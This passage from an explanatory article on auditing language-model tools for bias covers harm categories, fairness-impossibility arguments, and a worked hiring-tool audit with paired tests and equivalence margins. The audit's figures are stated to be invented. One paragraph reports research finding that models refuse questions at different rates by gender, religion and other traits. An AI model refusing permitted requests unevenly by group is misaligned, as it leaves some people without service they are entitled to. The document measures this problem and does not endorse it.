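The rule holds for every model on only two measures, cosine similarity and ROUGE-L. It fails in 18 of the 40 comparisons, though three of those failures are differences of 0.001 that could be due to rounding.

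On average, scores vary more across prompt sets than between models. For toxicity, the average spread is 0.361 across prompt sets and 0.098 between models. The other seven measures also vary more across prompt sets, though for the sentiment gap the averages are close, at 0.047 and 0.040. A different selection of prompts or models could change these results, since one set consists of prompts chosen to provoke toxic text and all five models come from OpenAI or Google.

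A score on one set of prompts is a poor guide to the score on another. GPT-4o's toxic fraction of 0.181 on the challenging prompts would greatly overstate the risk for a tool that summarises conversations, where the figure was 0.000. Its stereotype fraction of 0.029 on the nontoxic prompts would understate the risk for the same tool, where the figure was 0.089. The ranking of models also changes. GPT-4o had the lowest stereotype fraction of the five models on the challenging prompts but tied with one other model for the highest on the summaries, so a buyer who used the challenging prompts to choose a summarising tool would have picked one of the worst models by this measure.

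The experiment covers only text generation, so it doesn't test the branches for classification and recommendation. It also uses academic datasets rather than prompts from real products, as Bouchard acknowledges.

Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position: Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem*, found that the form of a request can change the conclusion of a bias evaluation even when the subject stays the same. They used four forms of request to ask one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to write about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. For each form, they counted stereotyped keywords in the texts about each of the four groups. The highest rate for any group was 23% in continued stories, 13% in notes on workplace incidents, 6.5% in descriptions of job applicants and 4% in personnel memos.

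If an auditor flags any rate above 5%, the model fails on stories and passes on memos for every group. Each rate comes from 200 responses, so the difference between 4% and 6.5% is only five responses and could easily be chance. The difference between stories and memos is far too large for that.

### What the procedure doesn't settle

The procedure assumes that the evaluator can draw a representative sample of prompts, which isn't possible for a public chatbot before launch. Bouchard recommends live scoring for toxicity, and it can also cover stereotypes. Even after launch, a single auditor may see only some kinds of user. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors pool summary statistics from their own queries, which together cover more of the population. An auditor secretly working with the model's provider could send invented figures, so the method limits how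 much any one participant can affect each round.

Bouchard's tests cover single replies, but people often have long conversations with chatbots, and earlier messages can change what a reply means. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "They should all be killed", which sounds like a threat on its own but is harmless after a remark about experiments with a bug in them. A bland reply like "yes, I agree" can also be harmful when it answers a hateful statement. An evaluator can handle both cases by sampling whole conversations and giving the rater or classifier the earlier messages.

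For an agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps, Bouchard suggests applying the procedure to each step separately. This can miss unfairness in the final decisions. Suppose an agent checks applicants first for skills and then for experience, and requires them to pass both. Applied to all applicants, each check would pass 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. If most men who pass one check also pass the other, but most women who pass one don't, 40 men and only 20 women might pass both. The agent would then select men twice as often, even though each check has equal selection rates on its own. The evaluator therefore has to measure the final decisions as well.

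The procedure also doesn't set an acceptable score, which depends on the law, the setting and what the people affected will tolerate. *Measuring What Matters* surveyed 791 measures from AI ethics research and found that only 213 (27%) came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. Few of the papers that gave a criterion discussed where to set a threshold. Vladimirova and colleagues ask evaluators to register or justify their thresholds, along with the prompts, the number of samples and the treatment of refusals. Fixing the threshold before the test prevents a company from choosing one that its tool happens to meet.

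### Can anyone certify a general-purpose model as fair?

Bouchard tests individual use cases partly because *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that a general-purpose language model can't be made fair across all its uses. Earlier proofs had shown that several measures of fairness can conflict. Anthis and colleagues make the stronger claim that such a model can't reliably satisfy even one demanding measure in every use.

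Their main reason is that fairness depends on who is being judged. Suppose a lender approves everyone who earns more than a fixed amount. In one town, 40% of each group earns that much, so the approval rates are equal. In another town, the figures are 40% and 20%, so the same rule produces a disparate impact ratio of 0.50. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Lechner and colleagues that no nontrivial model can be fair on every population it might be used on. Developers of conventional software can limit this problem by designing for one town or court district, but a general-purpose model has no such target population.

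Different uses also need different information. A lender may want a model that doesn't use gender, but someone writing an email about sexism at work needs one that does, and a doctor needs one that takes pregnancy into account. If a developer removed every attribute that is sensitive in some setting, the model would be of little use in any setting.

A developer also cannot keep the model unaware of groups, because ordinary text is full of information about people's age, sex and origins, and models can often guess these traits from what someone writes. In one of Anthis and colleagues' examples, Alice has an easy time in South America because she grew up in Portugal. If a developer deletes Portugal from the sentence, readers can no longer infer that she probably went to Brazil and spoke the language.

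Bouchard uses "fairness through unawareness" for prompts that don't mention a group, while Anthis and colleagues are concerned with what the model has learned from its training data, so the two positions are compatible. The model has learned a great deal about groups, which is one reason indirect signals such as dialect still affect its answers when a prompt contains no group words.

Anthis and colleagues also point out that some fairness standards assume a kind of product that chatbots may replace. A search engine can be fair to websites by giving similar sites similar exposure. But if a chatbot uses text from those sites to explain how to roast coffee beans, and sends nobody to them, none of the sites gets any exposure, so treating them equally means little.

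The word "impossibility" in the title overstates the paper's result. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their argument mathematically, that a new definition of fairness might avoid the problems, and that they did not measure how closely a real model could satisfy existing definitions. Their argument would count a model as a failure whether it was slightly unfair in a few settings or badly unfair in most. It is a strong reason to reject a certificate of fairness for every purpose, but it doesn't show that a particular tool can't be fair to a known group of users.

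Vladimirova and colleagues propose a "Fairness Card", a standard form on which developers report how they tested a model. They argue that if fairness varies with context, people need comparable evidence about how a model behaves in each one. They present this as a reply to Anthis and colleagues, whose paper they take to support local control of fairness over global evaluation. But Anthis and colleagues also call for tests in specific contexts, and for methods that would let evaluators run many more of them, so the two papers largely agree. Vladimirova and colleagues concede that a developer could still fill in the card using prompts that make the model look good, and that the card doesn't directly address unfair decisions about jobs or credit.

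In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody can foresee every use of a general-purpose model. They recommend separate responsibilities for providers, who make a model available, and deployers, who build it into a product. Providers should disclose which deployers use their models and study how their own design choices affect later uses. Deployers should report what people use the product for and how it personalises answers, and should test it before and after release.

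This division makes sense because the deployer is closer to the users. It also doesn't require providers to remove all bias from a model, which Raman and colleagues consider impossible. They note that a model trained to avoid racist language might no longer be able to find clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from living in a house.

To check whether a product works equally well for different groups, a deployer needs to know which groups its users belong to, and that information could endanger people such as migrants without legal status. Raman and colleagues recommend storing this information separately and collecting as little of it as possible. User reports can't replace it. For example, a woman who gets worse job suggestions than a man can't report the difference, because she never sees his list.

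### What the four categories leave out

An evaluator who follows the procedure correctly can still miss harms outside the four categories. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby et al., 2023) presents the broadest rival classification, based on a review of 172 articles and frameworks. It divides harms into five types. Three are the representational, allocative and quality-of-service harms introduced in the first section. The other two are interpersonal harms, such as loss of privacy, which affect relations between people, and social system harms, such as misinformation or environmental damage, which affect society as a whole.

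About 80% of the articles discussed more than one type of harm. Many of the interpersonal and social harms have nothing to do with bias, so it is reasonable that the four categories omit them. Omitting quality of service is harder to defend. Rauh and colleagues also treat it as a separate category, which they call capability fairness.

| Problem | Bouchard | Gallegos and colleagues | Shelby and colleagues | Rauh and colleagues |
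|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on a group | Toxicity | Representational | Representational | Representational |
| Stereotypes | Stereotyping | Representational | Representational | Representational |
| Erasure of a group | No category | Representational | Representational | Not listed separately |
| Worse performance for a group | No category | Representational | Quality of service | Capability fairness |
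| Unequal jobs, loans or care | Allocational harm | Allocational | Allocative | Allocational |
| Output changes with the group | Counterfactual unfairness | A fairness criterion, not a harm | Not listed | Not listed |

The same test can fall into different categories depending on the classification scheme. Rauh and colleagues classify BBQ, the question-answering benchmark from the section on stereotyping, as a test of capability fairness because it compares how accurately a model answers questions about different groups. *Measuring What Matters*, which uses the five types, puts a score for offensive text under interpersonal harm, whereas the four categories would put it under toxicity.

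This affects how well the review's totals show gaps in research. Of its 791 measures, 198 (25%) concern allocative harm, 104 (13%) representational harm and 53 (7%) quality of service. The review covers AI of every kind, including credit scoring and other systems that make decisions directly, so these totals can be consistent with the finding by Blodgett and colleagues that research on language rarely offered techniques for allocational harm. Its database search ended in August 2023, so it misses most tests designed for current chatbots.

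Quality of service matters for several of the five uses in the earlier table. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes work by Lin and colleagues, who found dialect bias in several leading models by rewriting Standard English questions in African American English. An evaluator can run this kind of test with questions that have known answers and compare the number of correct replies between the two dialects. A similarity score would show that the replies differ, but not which one is wrong. The same approach works for languages, if a fluent speaker checks that the translated questions are equally difficult.

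Meeting summaries have a related problem, because the tool usually works from an automatic transcript. Raman and colleagues cite research showing that speech recognition makes more mistakes with speakers of African American English, so a summary could misreport what those speakers said. Changing the names in the transcript wouldn't reveal this, since both versions would contain the same mistakes. The evaluator has to compare the summaries with recordings of the meetings.

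Refusing to answer is another form of poor service. Vladimirova and colleagues cite work by Khorramrouz and Levy, who found that models' refusal rates differed by gender, nationality, religion and sexual orientation. A refusal is neither toxic nor stereotyped, so a chatbot that refused half of all questions about Islam could still do very well on tests of toxicity and stereotyping. Evaluators should report refusals for each group instead of dropping them from the data. However, Vladimirova and colleagues saw almost no refusals in their own test, so the size of the problem depends on the model and the request.

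Erasure is difficult to detect because there may be no offensive output to flag. Shelby and colleagues quote a woman planning to marry her female partner who searched for lesbian weddings and kept finding straight ones. An evaluator could ask a chatbot for several hundred wedding plans without describing the couple, and count how many are for two women or two men. The word counts used for stereotyping can detect a group's absence only if the evaluator has listed terms for that group, so they miss groups that nobody thought to list.

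Text can also demean people without insulting them. Shelby and colleagues include in this category Latanya Sweeney's finding that advertisements for criminal background checks associated Black people's names with arrest, though the advertisements contained no slur. Rauh and colleagues give the example of digital assistants with female personas that behave subserviently. A test that examines only what the model says about women would miss this, because the problem is the character it plays. People from the affected group can review a sample of outputs and describe what they find degrading, which may show the evaluator what to count.

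Fixing one of these harms can make another worse. In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, Katzman and colleagues (2023) studied software that labels images and found that attempts to reduce some types of representational harm may conflict with each other. They also found that no measurement method corresponds to exactly one type of harm. The same conflict could arise if a developer trained a language model to avoid stereotypes about Muslims and the model began leaving Muslims out of its stories. Its stereotyping score would improve, and only a count of the characters would reveal the omission.

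## How does an auditor separate the four in practice?

An audit often starts with one output that somebody has complained about. Four questions help to sort it:

- Is the text itself an attack on a group?
- Does it tie a group to a trait or role?
- Would the output change if only the group changed?
- Did someone gain or lose an opportunity?

The table applies the questions to five cases from a hiring tool.

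| Output | Attack? | Group tied to a trait? | Changes with the group? | Opportunity affected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danielle is "a warm, supportive presence"; under the name Daniel, the same applicant "ran a charity's accounts" | No | Yes | Yes, if repeated runs agree | Only if a recruiter acts on it |
| A summary quotes a slur that the applicant removed as a content moderator | No | No | No | No |
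| A screener marks down career breaks and ignores names | No | No | No | Yes, more women than men lose interviews |
| Keisha gets a "no" and Emily a "yes" for the same CV, with one run each | No | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| The tool points Danielle, but not Daniel, to a scheme for women returning to engineering | No | No | Yes, for a stated reason | Yes, she gains one |

Danielle's summary is polite, stereotyped and counterfactually unfair. A reader who saw only this text couldn't be sure that it was a stereotype, because it never mentions women and her CV might describe her as supportive. The version under Daniel's name makes that explanation unlikely, so here the swap test is also evidence of stereotyping.

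The quotation is not any of the four kinds of bias, although a toxicity classifier would probably flag it. The auditor has to repeat the runs for both Keisha and Emily before drawing any conclusion, because the tool might have given Keisha a "yes" the next time. The scheme for women is a justified difference if the employer's policy on it is lawful and the auditor wrote that policy down before the test.

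### Planning an audit

Suppose a company has used a tool for six months to summarise job applications and recommend whether to shortlist each applicant. It has processed 3,000 applications from men and 3,000 from women. A few other applicants gave a different answer about their sex or none. There are too few of them to compare rates, so the auditor reads their summaries individually. The figures for this audit are invented.

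The auditor first writes down who could be harmed and how. A summary could insult an applicant's group, or describe women using a stereotype that recruiters absorb. An applicant could get a less favourable description because of their name, or lose an interview to someone no better qualified. The auditor also lists the words to count, the differences that would be justified, and the smallest gap that matters. The company agrees that a gap of two percentage points in shortlisting rates between applicants with men's names and those with women's names would be large enough to act on.

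The auditor then draws 1,200 real applications at random, 600 from each sex, and runs them with the company's own prompt and settings.

### Single summaries

The tool summarises each application five times, producing 6,000 summaries. A toxicity classifier flags 42 of them, and two people read each flagged summary alongside its application. Of the 42, 29 harmlessly mention a group, for example in a description of volunteer work for a gay men's health charity. Another 12 quote abuse that the applicant had dealt with at work. Only one attacks the applicant, calling them "typical of the immigrants who waste our time". The classifier's toxic fraction is 0.7%, but the readers confirm only one of the 6,000 summaries as toxic.

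The readers also check 300 unflagged summaries, each from a different application, and find no attacks. When a random sample of n texts contains no attacks, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n, which is 1% here. At that rate, the unflagged summaries could contain up to about 60 missed attacks. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the readers would have to check 3,000 summaries and find no attacks.

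The readers take only one summary per application because five summaries of the same CV are not independent evidence, and treating them as independent would make the result look more certain than it is. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, adjusts for this kind of repeated sampling.

While reading the 300 unflagged summaries, the auditor also finds six that call applicants over 50 "still energetic". The company had asked only about sex bias, so the auditor adds age to the traits to test.

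### Patterns across summaries

The auditor next takes one summary per application and counts how many summaries contain each of 20 words chosen in advance. "Supportive" appears in 150 of the 600 summaries of women (25%) and 90 of the 600 summaries of men (15%). The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if sex made no difference, is about 0.00002. "Organised" appears in 84 summaries of women and 60 of men, with a p-value of 0.033.

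A p-value below 0.05 usually counts as significant. But if sex made no difference to any of the words and the 20 tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value that low would be 64%. Holm's method corrects for this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next smallest with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. "Supportive" passes easily, but "organised" misses its threshold of about 0.0026, so the auditor doesn't report it as a finding.

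The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest of m p-values is at most 0.05 × k/m, then accepts the k results with the smallest p-values. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings, whereas Holm's method limits the chance of having any. Holm's method suits a finding that could lead to an accusation, and Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for things to investigate further. With either method, the auditor has to count every comparison made, including those with uninteresting results.

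Two race gaps in the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues were no longer significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Their p-values were 0.019 and 0.041, both below the usual threshold of 0.05, but with 14 models the strictest common correction (Bonferroni) lowers that threshold to 0.05/14, or about 0.0036.

The gap in "supportive" is therefore real, but it may exist because the women's CVs described more supporting roles. The auditor needs matched pairs to find out.

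### How many pairs?

The auditor resubmits each of the 1,200 applications with a name of the other sex, drawing on ten men's and ten women's names of similar frequency, and changes the pronouns to match. The number of pairs needed to test the shortlisting decision depends on how often the two versions get different answers. If d is the share of pairs that disagree and g is the gap to detect,

n = [(1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − g²)) / g]².

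The table gives the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting each of three gaps at the 5% significance level. The formula comes from the manual for *power pairedproportions*, a command in the statistics program Stata.

| Share of pairs that disagree | 1-point gap | 2-point gap | 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 4,707 | 1,175 | 186 |
| 10% | 7,847 | 1,960 | 312 |
| 20% | 15,696 | 3,923 | 626 |

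To estimate d, the auditor runs 300 applications twice with nothing changed, and the decision differs in 18 of them (6%). If names have no effect, swapped pairs should disagree about as often as these identical runs do. With d at 6%, the auditor needs at least 1,175 pairs, so the sample has 1,200.

A small pilot can give a misleading estimate of how many cases an audit needs. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured a clinical model's repeat-prompt baseline at 13.6% with four patient cases and 8.7% with sixteen. They calculate that producing 25 disagreements would take 184 cases at the first rate and 289 at the second. They call the target of 25 illustrative, and it would be too low for this audit. With 25 disagreements, a significant result requires a split of at least 18 to 7, which is a gap of 3.8 percentage points in 289 pairs.

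Pairing still greatly reduces the number of applications needed. If the auditor put men's names on some applications and women's names on others, detecting a two-point gap would take roughly 7,150 applications in each group, assuming the tool shortlists about a quarter of applicants. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison in general because it adds precision without requiring more data.

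### Testing the pairs

McNemar's test compares the two kinds of disagreement. If b pairs favour the man's name and c favour the woman's, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. In the audit, 74 pairs disagree on the shortlisting decision, 40 in favour of the man's name and 34 in favour of the woman's. The statistic is 36/74, or 0.49, so the test finds no gap.

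The result differs for "supportive", which appears only under the woman's name in 84 pairs and only under the man's in 48. The statistic is 36²/132, or 9.8 (p = 0.002). Across all 1,200 applications, the word appears in 21.5% of summaries under women's names and 18.5% under men's. The name therefore accounts for about three points of the original ten-point gap, and the content of the CVs accounts for the other seven. The three points are counterfactual unfairness as well as stereotyping, because the tool describes otherwise identical applicants differently according to their sex.

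A count of changed summaries alone could have hidden this gap. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore advise reporting the baseline for each kind of decision under both names or descriptions being compared, along with a test of direction such as McNemar's.

They also advise testing with the live system's settings. Making the model always choose the most probable next word removed all disagreement between identical runs for three of the four models they ran on their own computer, but not for a model they reached over the internet. This setting also changes what the auditor is testing. If changing the applicant's name raises the chance of a "yes" from 49% to 51%, a tool with normal randomness treats both applicants almost the same, but a tool that always takes the likeliest answer flips from "no" to "yes" every time.

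McNemar's test has several versions. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the exact conditional version and the version with a continuity correction have considerably less power than the simple formula, so they need more pairs. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend an exact version. Gao and colleagues used the continuity correction, which makes little difference with 24,024 pairs. Because each job advertisement supplied four pairs, they also resampled whole advertisements when they calculated the uncertainty.

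If the tool also returns a score or probability, the auditor should compare those too. *Compared to What?* points out that a count of changed decisions misses a fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85. In its experiments, measures that used the probabilities were much better at detecting effects.

### When can an auditor claim "no difference"?

The test of shortlisting decisions found no significant gap, but a test with very few pairs would rarely find one even in a biased tool. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes this point about testing whether a compressed model is as good as the original, and recommends an equivalence test. The evaluator declares a margin in advance, then tests separately whether the data rule out a gap above the margin and a gap below its negative. In practice, the evaluator checks that the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely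 inside the margin.

In the audit, men's names have an advantage of 6 pairs in 1,200, or 0.5 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −0.7 to 1.7. The whole interval is within the agreed margin of ±2 points, so the auditor can report that any effect of names on shortlisting is probably smaller than 2 points. If the auditor had tested 300 pairs, with 10 favouring men's names and 8 favouring women's, the interval would have run from −1.7 to 3.0. McNemar's test would again have been non-significant, but the auditor could not have claimed equivalence because the interval extends beyond the margin.

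Even a tool with no true gap has only about a 76% chance of passing with 1,200 pairs. A tool that passes may still have a gap, and a disadvantage of two percentage points would mean 60 fewer interviews among 3,000 women.

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* illustrates the difference between failing to detect a difference and showing that any difference is small. In the larger of its two experiments, none of 1,386 comparisons between patient groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For pain ratings, the study also showed that every difference was smaller than one point on a scale from 0 to 10. For opioid decisions, the paper reports "no detected difference, not proof of none" because the first experiment could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points.

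### The real applicants

To check for allocational harm, the auditor examines the recommendations the tool actually made for all 6,000 applicants. The table splits them by whether the applicant had taken a career break.

| | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| No career break | 810 of 2,700 (30%) | 540 of 1,800 (30%) |
| Career break | 15 of 300 (5%) | 60 of 1,200 (5%) |
| All applicants | 825 of 3,000 (27.5%) | 600 of 3,000 (20%) |

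The ratio of selection rates is 0.73, even though the tool treats men and women with the same career history alike. The swap test could not detect this disparity because it leaves career breaks unchanged.

The company might reply that applicants without career breaks are better qualified. To check, the auditor has specialists assess random samples of applicants, with names, career breaks and the tool's recommendations hidden. They judge 45 of 300 rejected men (15%) and 75 of 300 rejected women (25%) to be qualified. They also assess 200 shortlisted applicants of each sex and find 80% qualified in both groups.

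Scaled up to the whole pool, these figures imply that the tool rejected about 326 of 986 qualified men (33%) and 600 of 1,080 qualified women (56%). Differences in qualification therefore don't explain the gap. The auditor still has to compare the final interview lists, since recruiters may have overruled some recommendations.

### Why not one score?

Combining these results into a single fairness score can hide a serious problem. Suppose the company converts each result to a scale from 0 to 100. One attack in 6,000 summaries becomes 99.98, the ten-point gap in "supportive" becomes 90, the half-point shortlisting gap between names becomes 99.5, and the selection ratio becomes 73. The average is 91, a high score even though the tool rejects more than half of the qualified women.

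Suppose a rival tool has the same word gap and swap result as the current tool and shortlists men and women equally, but includes an attack in 5% of its summaries. Its scores are 95, 90, 99.5 and 100, which average 96, so the company would choose it over the current tool and get 300 toxic summaries in every 6,000.

Different weights would change the ranking, and measurement can't determine the right ones because they depend on a judgment about how many insults are as bad as one lost interview. The scales are also arbitrary, since a toxic fraction of 5% lowers the score by the same five points as a five-point gap in the use of one word, although the first is terrible and the second may be minor.

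Averaging the four results also assumes that they measure the same underlying thing. Abdullah X argues from the Chilean surname results that association and treatment are distinct and that evaluators should measure each directly. Each fault in the audit also needs its own remedy. The company could filter out attacks, rewrite the summary instructions so that the tool doesn't use "supportive" without evidence, and stop the tool from marking down career breaks. If the company needs a single verdict, it can set a limit for each result and require the tool to meet all of them.

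### Why practitioners don't use published tests

The auditor in this example built most of the tests from the company's own data. Real practitioners often do the same, even where published tests exist. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (Harvey, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) reports 2024 interviews with 12 people whose work includes testing language-model systems for these harms. The interviewees knew of tools such as StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, but at most two of them used any given published tool. Five said they couldn't use any.

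The interviewees' main objections were that the instruments didn't measure what they were supposed to, or didn't fit the product. One found that many samples in a dataset meant to reveal gender bias in hate speech detection merely contained gender keywords. Others kept finding mislabelled items. Another, whose product was for the workplace, needed tests of workplace situations, not general chat. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024), an earlier report on the interviews, says that 11 of the 12 interviewees raised each of the two main objections. Six also distrusted public benchmarks because a model may have seen the answers in training.

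Even a suitable test could produce a score that nobody knew how to use. "You end up with a number", one researcher said, and you then have to decide when it becomes a problem. Harvey and colleagues suggest that designers publish the usual range of scores on known datasets, so that users can tell whether a score of 0.3 is high. They also want designers to define the harm before building the test. A test for negative stereotypes, for example, may do badly at finding flattering ones.

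Practitioners also faced obstacles unrelated to quality. Some companies had promised not to send customers' data to outside tools, and some datasets had unsuitable licences. One practitioner's company wanted about 30 test cases that its model must never fail, and such a set is hard to extract from a large benchmark. Some practitioners gave low priority to harms they didn't know how to fix. Others had colleagues who thought testing wasn't worthwhile because modern models were so unlikely to demean anyone, but this overlooks stereotypes that are expressed politely.

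Few of the practitioners considered whether a test would give similar results when repeated. Harvey and colleagues suspect this is because the instruments had already failed for other reasons. But tests that companies write themselves can be just as unreliable, so they still need a repeat-prompt baseline.

The interviews show what kinds of difficulty exist but not how common they are. The researchers got one interview from cold emails to 73 people and found the other participants through contacts and social media. People frustrated with published tests may have been more willing to talk.

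### What LangFair automates

Bouchard and colleagues at the American health company CVS Health maintain LangFair, an open-source library that lets users fit the tests to their product by supplying their own prompts. Its AutoEval function runs most of the text tests with one command (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, *LangFair*, 2025). The function searches the prompts for words that mention a group, generates responses, creates matched pairs if it finds such words, and calculates scores for toxicity, stereotyping and counterfactual fairness. Separate functions compare lists of recommendations, or selection and error rates.

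LangFair searches for group words using built-in lists for gender and for race or ethnicity, and users have to supply their own lists for other traits. Without a list of names, AutoEval could also skip the swap test for applications that contain names but no words like "she".

LangFair's scores also need interpretation, because the measures listed on its project page don't include a repeat-prompt baseline. The user can calculate one, since the library can return 25 responses to each prompt.

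In the invented audit, LangFair could have produced the toxicity scores and word counts, and calculated the selection ratio of 0.73 once the auditor supplied the decisions and each applicant's sex. The auditor would still have had to sample the applications, read the flagged summaries, agree on the two-point margin, find the career breaks behind the ratio, and arrange for specialists to judge who was qualified.
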